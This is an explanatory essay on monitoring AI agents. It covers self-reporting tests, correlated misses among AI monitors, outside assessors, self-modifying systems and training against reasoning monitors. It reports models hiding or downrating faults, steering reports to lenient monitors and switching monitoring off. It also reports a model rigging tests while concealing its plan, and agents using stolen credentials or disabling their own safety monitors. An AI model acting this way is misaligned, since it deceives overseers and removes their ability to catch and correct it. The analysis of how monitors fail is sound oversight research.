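When reporting was optional, the models made about 16% as many reports as GPT-5 judged warranted. When they had to use one of the tools at least once, the figure rose to about 87%. When the instructions tied their evaluation to using a tool, it reached 147%, so there were more reports than faults. When tool use was compulsory, gpt-oss-120b reported in about 72% of cases, although only about 57% warranted it, so at least a fifth of its reports were false.

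The extra reports concerned minor faults. Golchin and Wetter found that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour and hardly ever reported medium-severity misbehaviour. This seems to partly reflect how the models rated themselves. In one case that GPT-5 rated as severe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported the fault but rated it as low in severity. A company that sorted reports by the model's own rating would have given this one low priority.

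The models also preferred lenient monitors. Most chose an AI monitor over a human one and said it was more efficient or less of a burden, though the tool descriptions mentioned neither. Golchin and Wetter then offered them an AI monitor and three human ones, labelled junior, senior and lead. The models sent most reports to the AI or the junior monitor, far fewer to the senior, and almost none to the lead.

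Efficiency does not easily explain this pattern, since a lead reviewer need not be slower than a junior one. The pattern could still be innocent, because people in offices usually take small problems to junior colleagues, and a model that sincerely rated its fault as minor might do the same. The result therefore does not establish that the models were trying to escape scrutiny. Even if they were not, a severe fault that a model rated as minor would reach the wrong reviewer.

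In another version, the first two attempts to use the chosen tool failed. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash switched monitoring off in at most 3% of runs, but gpt-oss-120b did so in 20% to 24%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 47% of runs with two monitors to choose from. Developers who let an agent open its own monitoring channel would be wise not to let it close the channel.

Golchin and Wetter's test cannot fully separate a model that conceals a fault from one that has not noticed it. They interpret the low reporting rate as unwillingness, because all four models are good at using tools. But a model can use a reporting tool perfectly and still not recognise that a hint influenced it, and the hint experiments suggest that models often do not mention this influence.

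Training may improve the results. Golchin and Wetter cite work by Lee and colleagues in which agents learned to report their own scheming through a tool. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. The four models that Golchin and Wetter tested had no such training.

### When a self-report is evidence

An admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial, and the size of the difference depends on a model's measured reporting rates. Suppose that 1% of runs are faulty and that a model makes a false admission after 2.5% of its correct runs, the highest rate that *Did you lie?* found for the two Qwen models. The table compares a model that reports 16% of its faults with a better one that reports 95%:

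| | Reports 16% of faults | Reports 95% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault after an admission | 6.1% | 27.7% |
| Chance of a fault after no admission | 0.86% | 0.05% |

An admission from the first model makes it about six times as likely that a fault occurred. That justifies a closer look, though most admissions would still be false. The first model's silence hardly changes the estimate. The second model's silence is quite good evidence that nothing went wrong, provided that the 95% figure also holds for the kind of fault in question and for a model that does not think it is being tested.

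An agent's admission is much more useful if a monitor can check it, for instance by reading the line of the scoring program that the agent reports altering. If the agent reports that it "may have been influenced by a hint", the monitor has no such line to read and can test the report only by running the task again without the hint.

If an agent's written reasoning reveals a plan to break a rule, that is good grounds for stopping the agent, because waiting for proof could allow the harm. Reasoning that looks innocent deserves much less weight, especially if the agent could easily have done the task without writing any reasoning. If the agent writes that the user authorised a deletion, the monitor should check the user's messages and treat the deletion as unauthorised if they contain no such authorisation.

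## Who checks the monitor, and whether monitors fail together

A monitor that checks an agent's account against other records can also be faulty. A company could add a meta-level monitor to check it, but that monitor could be faulty too, and so could the next one. Catriona Kennedy, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, calls this the homunculus problem in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (2008). The name comes from a bad theory of vision, in which a little man inside the head watches the images from the eyes. He would need a smaller man inside his own head to see them.

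The regress would not matter much if each level caught most of what the level below missed. Suppose an agent's monitor misses 10% of faults, and each further level re-examines everything the level below cleared and misses 10% of the remaining faults. Two levels together would miss 1% of faults and three would miss 0.1%, so the company could stop adding levels once the miss rate was tolerable. This calculation assumes that someone has measured each level's miss rate, and that a fault that gets past one level is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

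Engineers can end the chain of monitors in three ways. They can make the last monitor a program simple enough to verify, have the monitors check one another, or have people test the last monitor.

A proof checker of a few hundred lines can end the chain of monitors because people can read all of it. The Simplex architecture also relies on a small verified component to decide when the backup takes over. Nobody can verify a language model's judgement in this way. A simple program can still check some facts about an AI monitor, though not whether its verdicts are right. For example, it can check the list of runs started on the company's computers against the list of runs that have a verdict, and raise an alarm if any are missing.

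### Three machines that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), three engineers at the University of Illinois, worked out when a group of machines can find its own faulty members, even though any of the machines doing the testing might be faulty. They set out the theory, now called the PMC model after their initials, in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, which appeared in a journal in 1967.

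Each machine tests some of the others and gives each a verdict of 0 for "works" or 1 for "faulty". A working machine's verdict is always correct, but a faulty machine may give either verdict, whatever the state of the machine it tests.

Take three machines in a ring, where A tests B, B tests C and C tests A. If at most one of them is faulty, these are the possible results:

| Faulty machine | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on C | C's verdict on A |
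|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

No pattern appears in more than one row, so the verdicts always identify the faulty machine. Suppose B's verdict on C is 0 and C's verdict on A is 1. If C were faulty, B would also have to be faulty, because it cleared C, but at most one machine is faulty. C therefore works, and its verdict that A is faulty is correct.

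The method fails if two machines are faulty. If A and B are both faulty, A may clear B while B reports C as faulty. C correctly reports A as faulty, which gives the pattern 0, 1, 1. A fault in C alone could produce the same pattern, so an engineer who assumed a single fault would replace C, the only machine that worked.

Preparata and colleagues proved a general bound. To identify up to t faulty machines from a single round of tests, the number of machines n must satisfy

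n ≥ 2t + 1,

and at least t other machines must test each one.

A group of 2t machines is too small because half of them could be faulty. The working machines would clear one another and report the faulty ones, but the faulty machines could also clear one another and report the working ones, so nobody could tell from the verdicts which half works. The second condition is necessary because if fewer than t machines tested a particular machine, all of its testers could be faulty, and nobody could tell whether it was faulty too.

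These conditions are not always enough. Suppose A and B test each other and A also tests C. If A and B each report the other as faulty and A reports C as working, either A or B could be faulty. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, showed that the two conditions are enough if no two machines test each other, as in the ring.

If at most t machines are faulty, engineers can always find them by placing 2t + 1 machines in a circle and having each test the next t. For t = 10, this takes 21 machines and 210 tests. If the engineers need to find only one faulty machine at a time, and can replace it before testing again, 39 tests per round are enough.

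The bound holds even if the faulty machines coordinate their verdicts, because the model allows them to give any verdicts. The model's other assumptions are harder to meet with AI monitors. It assumes that a working machine never makes a mistake, but GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the sandbagging in METR's tests without being broken. It also assumes that the company knows most of its monitors work. Five machines satisfy the bound for two faults, but if all five are copies of one language model, a single flaw could make them all faulty.

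### Monitors that repair each other

Kennedy applied mutual checking to the parts of a single agent, starting from Sloman's meta-management, the layer that evaluates an agent's own deliberation. A single layer of this kind cannot independently check itself, so an attacker who disables it also disables the agent's means of recovery. Kennedy therefore proposed two or more meta-levels, each of which monitors the agent's ordinary reasoning and the other meta-levels, and can modify them. Because the meta-levels monitor each other, the agent does not need an endless series of higher monitors.

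In an earlier program, Kennedy had tested a simple version on a simulated vehicle that collected treasure, avoided ditches and had to keep its energy supply charged. The vehicle's software consisted of rules, and each meta-level could read a record of which rules had recently run. With two meta-levels, training had three phases:

1. In a protected environment, both meta-levels learned which patterns of rules were normal for the vehicle.
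2. Faults then affected only the vehicle's ordinary software. The meta-levels took turns repairing it, and each learned what the other's normal repair work looked like.
3. In full operation, faults could affect any component, including the meta-levels.

A meta-level diagnosed a failure only if both the pattern of rules was abnormal and the vehicle's situation had unexpectedly worsened. It then replaced the faulty component with a trusted backup. Kennedy tested this by planting faults, including some in the fault-detection software, and the repairs succeeded. Requiring both signs should reduce false alarms, but a fault that did no visible harm would go unrepaired.

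The meta-levels run at the same time, because if they took turns, a faulty component could stop the others by never handing over control. Only their repairs need coordination. Kennedy suggests that the first meta-level to decide on a repair should temporarily block the others, so that they do not undo each other's work. That would be dangerous if an attacker controlled the quickest meta-level, so Kennedy also considers majority voting. The method worked with three meta-levels, the minimum under the PMC bound for one fault, but Kennedy describes large real systems as a significant challenge.

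Kennedy also points out that a second meta-level has no grounds for questioning the first if both have the same knowledge and use the same methods. The two could differ if, for instance, one tracked which rules run and the other examined how the contents of the agent's memory change.

### Majority votes and shared misses

The benefit of a vote depends almost entirely on whether monitors miss the same faults. If three monitors each miss a fraction m of faults independently, a majority vote misses a fault when at least two of them do:

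P(majority misses) = 3m²(1 − m) + m³.

For m = 10%, this is 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. If the three monitors always miss the same faults, the vote still misses 10%.

Real monitors are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose some faults are invisible to all three, and the monitors miss the other faults independently, so that each still misses 10% overall:

| Faults invisible to all three | Missed by a majority vote | Missed if any one monitor can raise the alarm |
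|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding more monitors of the same kind cannot reduce misses below the figure in the first column. Letting any one monitor raise the alarm also increases false alarms. If three monitors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, about 14% of correct runs would trigger an alarm, compared with 0.7% under a majority vote.

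Voting increases the miss rate if each monitor misses more than half of the faults. Three independent monitors that each miss 70%, like the weakest models in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, would miss 78% by majority vote.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Software engineers had hoped that different people writing the same program would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams work separately from one specification, and the computer runs all their programs and uses the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports new interest in it because language models have made writing many versions much cheaper.

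In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

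Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases.

On some cases, however, as many as eight of the 27 programs failed. If each program had failed independently on 1% of cases, more often than any of them did, the chance of eight or more failing on the same case at least once in a million cases would have been about 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog.

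The students could make the same mistakes without copying from one another. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that people often mishandle the same boundary cases. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment shows that developing programs separately does not guarantee that they fail independently. It does not establish how often other programs fail together, because it covered only one problem and most of the students had little professional experience.

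Testing cannot easily provide that guarantee either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, engineers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

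Two versions can still be useful if the system can respond safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a railway signalling system in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that switched the signals to red if its two programs produced different results, so nobody had to know which program was right. A company could pause an agent when two monitors disagree, but this would not help when both miss the same fault.

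### Shared errors among language models

Language models have more in common than the students did. Their developers often train them on similar text with similar methods, and some models are modified copies of others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the effect with the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong answer:

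| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

After allowing for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer added only about 7 percentage points to models' agreement on errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture added another 8 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Buying a monitor from a different developer should therefore help somewhat, but most of the agreement may remain. One pair on Helm, from Google and the software company Writer, chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

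More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get more independent monitors by choosing more accurate ones.

Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same one. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

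How often models choose the same wrong answer is not quite the figure a company needs. Two monitors that miss a fault have both given the verdict "no fault", so they always agree. The company needs to know how often they miss the same fault. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that can be used for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

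Here two models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent monitors that each catch 90% of faults would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. If the two monitors agreed on 91%, κ would be 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. They would both miss 5.5% of faults, compared with 1% if they were independent.

Goel and colleagues extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each answer. They found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after they controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

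Similarity also rose with capability across 130 models. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers for this result, so that one developer's habits could not explain it.

They acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and showed a correlation rather than a cause. Both papers used models well behind those of late 2026, and neither tested monitors reading the records of agents at work. The results are good reason to doubt that AI monitors miss faults independently, but they don't provide a value of κ for any real pair of monitors. Hall and Thompson list as an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

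### METR's AI analysts

METR had to rely on monitors nobody had verified when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis of the 1,300 transcripts to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the problems this caused.

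The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the researchers could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

METR suspects its own account may be too charitable, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used for the analysis, tended to take the viewpoint of the agents it studied. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent running the same model review the case, it made the error worse. It concluded that the first agent might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other attacking agents had approved it.

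GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice its analysis agents lying, but it is not confident that it would have caught any lies.

The researchers had a better way to check whether their records were complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself. The sample was small, but its margin of error is easy to calculate, whereas nobody knew the analysis agents' error rate.

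METR believes that a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI.

### Measuring a monitor's coverage and misses

Nobody can verify an AI monitor the way they would a proof checker, so a company has to measure its performance. Google DeepMind proposes measuring coverage, detection and response time, according to Diario TI (2026).

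Coverage, the share of activity a monitor examines, limits how many faults it can catch. If faults are equally common everywhere, a monitor that examines 90% of runs and misses 10% of the faults in them catches only 81% of all faults. Outside reviewers found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, including the traffic that contained the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, a fault would have to occur about 350 times for the sample to have an even chance of including it.

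Faults can also take a long time to detect. Diario TI reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the company found out 72 days later, on 28 September.

A company can measure how well a monitor detects faults by planting some, as Kennedy did, and counting how many the monitor misses. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that monitors need examples in which it is certain whether the fault is present. One way to produce them is to give an agent an ordinary task together with a harmful side task. The examples also need to be replaced regularly as the monitored agents change.

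Planted faults can also show whether monitors fail together. Suppose a company gives two monitors the same 1,000 planted faults and each misses 100. If their misses are independent, about 10 faults should get past both. If 55 do, κ is 0.5, and the second monitor adds much less protection than its own miss rate suggests. The company could then look for what those 55 faults have in common.

### Runs that people read at random

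Planted faults include only the kinds somebody thought of, but people can discover other kinds by reading runs the monitors have cleared. The usual review of flagged runs, which GovAI describes, never reveals the faults a monitor missed. OpenAI sends a random 5% sample of cleared activity to a language model, which may share the blind spots of the agent it watches.

Few of the runs that reviewers read at random will contain a rare fault. Random reading is more useful for checking whether the planted faults resemble real ones and for noticing common problems that no monitor was checking for.

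Human review helps because people's mistakes are likely to differ from a language model's. That advantage shrinks if the reviewers read only a summary by the same model, as METR's researchers often had to. People also make mistakes, so human review doesn't end the regress with certainty.

### Evidence from separate sources

Monitors are also more likely to fail together when they read the same evidence. If an agent's written reasoning contains a persuasive excuse, every monitor that reads it may accept the excuse. In AISI's simulation, misses rose from 19% to 51% when a monitor saw the agent's reasoning. According to Diario TI, METR found a similar effect in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, where a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

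Three monitors that each read the full transcript could therefore perform worse than two monitors that read different evidence, one only the actions and the other only the network records. A company can test this by planting faults and comparing how well different combinations of models and evidence detect them. Giving monitors different evidence may reduce shared misses more than using models from different developers, since sharing a developer made little difference in Kim and colleagues' results. No study has yet directly compared these two approaches for monitors of agents.

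### Assessment by outsiders

Staff who build a monitor may share its blind spots, so a company also needs assessors who did not build it. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose any removals.

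METR also examined Anthropic's monitoring. In October it concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. If that is right, the company will need better monitors as its models become more capable.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes:

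- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. Months of internal use without an alarm are good evidence that attempts at subversion were rare if the monitors would catch 90% of them, but weak evidence if they would catch only 10%. The fourth claim covers only reasoning, so Apollo would also need to know how much internal activity the monitors examined and whether they could detect an attempt from actions alone.

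Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence Apollo publishes. It also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR will examine one large training run, while a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors still depends on an agreement about its scope. Another assessor, Transluce, will examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.

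Financial ties can also compromise an assessor's independence. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such ties. Anthropic is also discussing pilot projects with non-profits, which would use their own funding.

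## What happens when the watched system can change itself or its monitor

A monitor's miss rate, even if carefully measured in November, may be out of date by January. The agents it watches may behave differently by then, because an agent can rewrite its own code and further training can alter the model behind it. An agent's actions can also disable the monitor or change the records the monitor reads.

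### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

One way to control self-rewriting is to allow only changes that the machine has proved to be improvements. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical design that works this way.

A Gödel machine starts with software in two parts. One part deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's goal. A typical goal is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

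u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

Here r(t) is the reward at the present step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E means the expected value.

The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than leaving the software as it is. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the program, which may overwrite any of the software, including the searcher.

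The machine compares a rewrite with keeping its current software and continuing to search, so it does not simply take the first improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total from 100 units to 120, but further searching would lead to 140, even after accounting for the resources the search uses. Switching now would then be worse than waiting, so the machine could not prove that switching is better.

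The searcher can extend a proof only through six fixed instructions, none of which can add an incorrect step. But a proof can still support a bad change if the axioms or the goal are flawed. If the reward doesn't account for backups, the machine might prove that deleting its backup routine is useful because this frees computing time. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite can be optimal even if it destroys the proof searcher. Any later changes would then come without proofs, so an outside monitor that relied on reading proofs could not check them.

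A Gödel machine must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber argues that this should not worry anyone, because people could not do much without a proof either. But engineers accept most software changes because of test results, so a Gödel machine would reject many changes that they would make.

### Löb's theorem and the choice of a successor

A rewrite is particularly hard to justify when the new version will act on proofs of its own. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955.

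Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". According to the theorem, T can prove this formula only when it can also prove φ itself, although one might expect T to prove the formula for every φ.

This follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. That amounts to proving the enlarged theory's consistency, because a contradiction in it would give T a proof of φ. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

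Now suppose that agent A takes an action only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It could hand its work over to B, a faster agent with the same theory and the same rule:

1. A may hand over only if it can prove in T that everything B does will be safe.
2. A cannot check B's actions in advance, because B's advantage is that it will find actions A has not thought of. A knows only that B will take an action b if B has a proof in T that b is safe.
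3. A therefore has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". Writing S(b) for "b is safe", it needs T to prove □S(b) → S(b) for every action b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove S(b) itself for every action b, including deleting the database and all its backups.
5. If T also proves that some action is unsafe, T contradicts itself, and its proofs are worthless.
6. If T is consistent, then, A cannot complete step 3 and cannot approve B.

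A system can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Standard set theory, for example, proves that everything provable in ordinary arithmetic is true. But each successor could then prove less than the one before.

The obstacle applies only when A approves B's actions in advance, without seeing the proofs. If B submits each proof before it acts, A can confirm that the action is safe by checking the proof, without relying on step 3. A small proof checker can therefore oversee a far more capable system, but it has to check the proof for every action.

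### Partial ways round the obstacle

One response to this obstacle is to start with a stack of theories, each of which can prove that the one below it is sound. An agent at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, and so on, but the agent at the bottom cannot approve a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

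Making it easier for an agent to rely on its successors can lead it to put off a task forever. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that must press a button but can do so on any day. It may leave the job to the next day's version of itself if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. If it can rely on that version's reasoning, it concludes that the next day's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Every day's agent reasons in the same way, so none presses it. Fallenstein and Soares showed that simple designs in their model suffered from either this problem or the opposite one, Löb's obstacle, and offered partial solutions.

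Another reply is to give up certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

The best-known result on probabilistic self-trust comes from logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. If Pₙ(φ) is the probability the method gives to φ at step n, and m is a later step, then roughly

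Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For example, the method's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 90%, is at least about 90%. It can therefore rely on its later probabilities without a proof that they are sound. The result holds only in the limit of large n, and the method is far too slow for practical use. The result also covers only what a later version will conclude, not whether that version will pursue the same goal. Small risks would add up over many rewrites, as small errors in a world model do over many steps.

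Löb's theorem would matter for a gatekeeper that relied on proofs and had to approve its own, more powerful replacement. It does not directly limit today's AI systems, because no company requires a proof before replacing one model with another. Like undecidability, the theorem rules out a certain kind of guarantee but does not give an error rate for a system that people judge by experiment.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

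Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-rewriting system that replaces the proofs with tests. It begins with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model inside the agent stays the same, and only the code around it changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
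2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the original:

| Test | Model inside the agent | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to existing software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
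| Polyglot, which covers several programming languages (50 tasks used in the search) | o3-mini | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot (all tasks) | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench with a different model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Progress soon slowed in a version where the original agent wrote all the changes, so part of the gain came from agents getting better at improving agents.

The two Polyglot results show a weakness of relying on tests. The gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search but only 16.5 on the full set. With 50 tasks, chance alone could explain a gap of this size, but choosing the highest scorer from many agents also favours agents that scored well by luck. A developer who tried many versions of an agent and kept the one that a monitor flagged least would likewise favour versions that avoided flags by luck.

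Some ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them, but keeping weaker versions lets a new fault survive and spread to later ones. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents but warn that if the tests leave out a property such as safety, misalignment could grow over successive generations. In a separate experiment, an agent interfered with a check meant to detect a fault instead of correcting the fault.

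A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench took about two weeks, which is roughly one new version every four hours. At that rate, a company that tested its monitor once a week would go through about 40 versions of the system between tests. Live-SWE-Agent changes even faster. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so even a test on the same morning might not cover the version that causes a problem.

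Zhang and colleagues did not let their agents alter the archive or the method of choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A fault in such a system could affect how it makes every later change.

### Training a model against its monitor

Training a system can make its monitor less effective even if the monitor stays the same. In a March 2025 experiment, OpenAI gave a reasoning model partly finished software and asked it to make all the tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, for example by making the tests skip themselves, and often stated its plan openly in its reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o, read this reasoning, and OpenAI lowered the first model's reward whenever GPT-4o found evidence of cheating.

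The model trained with the penalty solved more tasks honestly and cheated less often than a model trained without it. But the penalty did not stop most of the cheating, and the monitor missed almost all of what remained. In one case, the model discussed in its reasoning where an error in the program might be, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats in 40% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of these. After training with the penalty, the model cheats in 25% of runs and the monitor catches 4%:

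| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 40% | 25% |
| Runs the monitor flags | 36% | 1% |
| Runs with cheating the monitor misses | 4% | 24% |

A developer who looked only at the flags would conclude that training had almost eliminated the cheating, although undetected cheating had become six times as common.

This experiment shows that penalizing a model can train it to remove the evidence on which the penalty depends. It does not show that the model could hide from every monitor, because OpenAI's monitor read only the model's reasoning. A monitor that also read the model's actions could have detected the altered test.

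During training without the penalty, the model found two tricks that worked in nearly every task. OpenAI's staff fixed the flaws that made the tricks possible. This removed the reward for cheating without training the model to stop writing about it.

### Reasoning graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally exposed some of its models to a similar pressure. When companies train a model by reinforcement learning, they often use a second model, called a grader, to score its answers. OpenAI wrote a program to search its past training runs and found that some graders had been able to read the models' reasoning as well as their answers. One of the affected models was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company uses to monitor its staff's coding agents. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

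These graders were not looking for bad thoughts, so any pressure on the reasoning was much weaker than in the 2025 experiment. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Showing graders the reasoning changed their grades about as often as slightly changing their instructions did. OpenAI also deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

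Outside reviewers of a draft mostly agreed, but pointed out that the comparison of graders could miss a small effect. If two graders with different wording disagree on 3% of answers anyway, the comparison cannot rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. Even a small bias might matter over a very long training run.

Average monitorability is also a poor measure of changes in rare statements. If a model mentioned a worrying goal in one run out of 1,000 and training taught it to stop mentioning it, the average would hardly change. Even before that training, a developer who read 1,000 runs would have about a 37% chance of finding no such statement, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The reviewers thought that such a model would probably still reveal a harmful action while planning it, but that developers could lose an early warning about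 its goals.

Even if graders never see a model's reasoning, rewards for the final answer can still affect that reasoning. Developers also often train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits of concealment.

### Agents that disabled their own monitoring

An agent can also act on its monitor directly. On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol took the instruction "do not send messages on Slack" to cover security alerts, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The agent was repairing a testing system, but the user had given the instruction earlier, during a search of old Slack messages.

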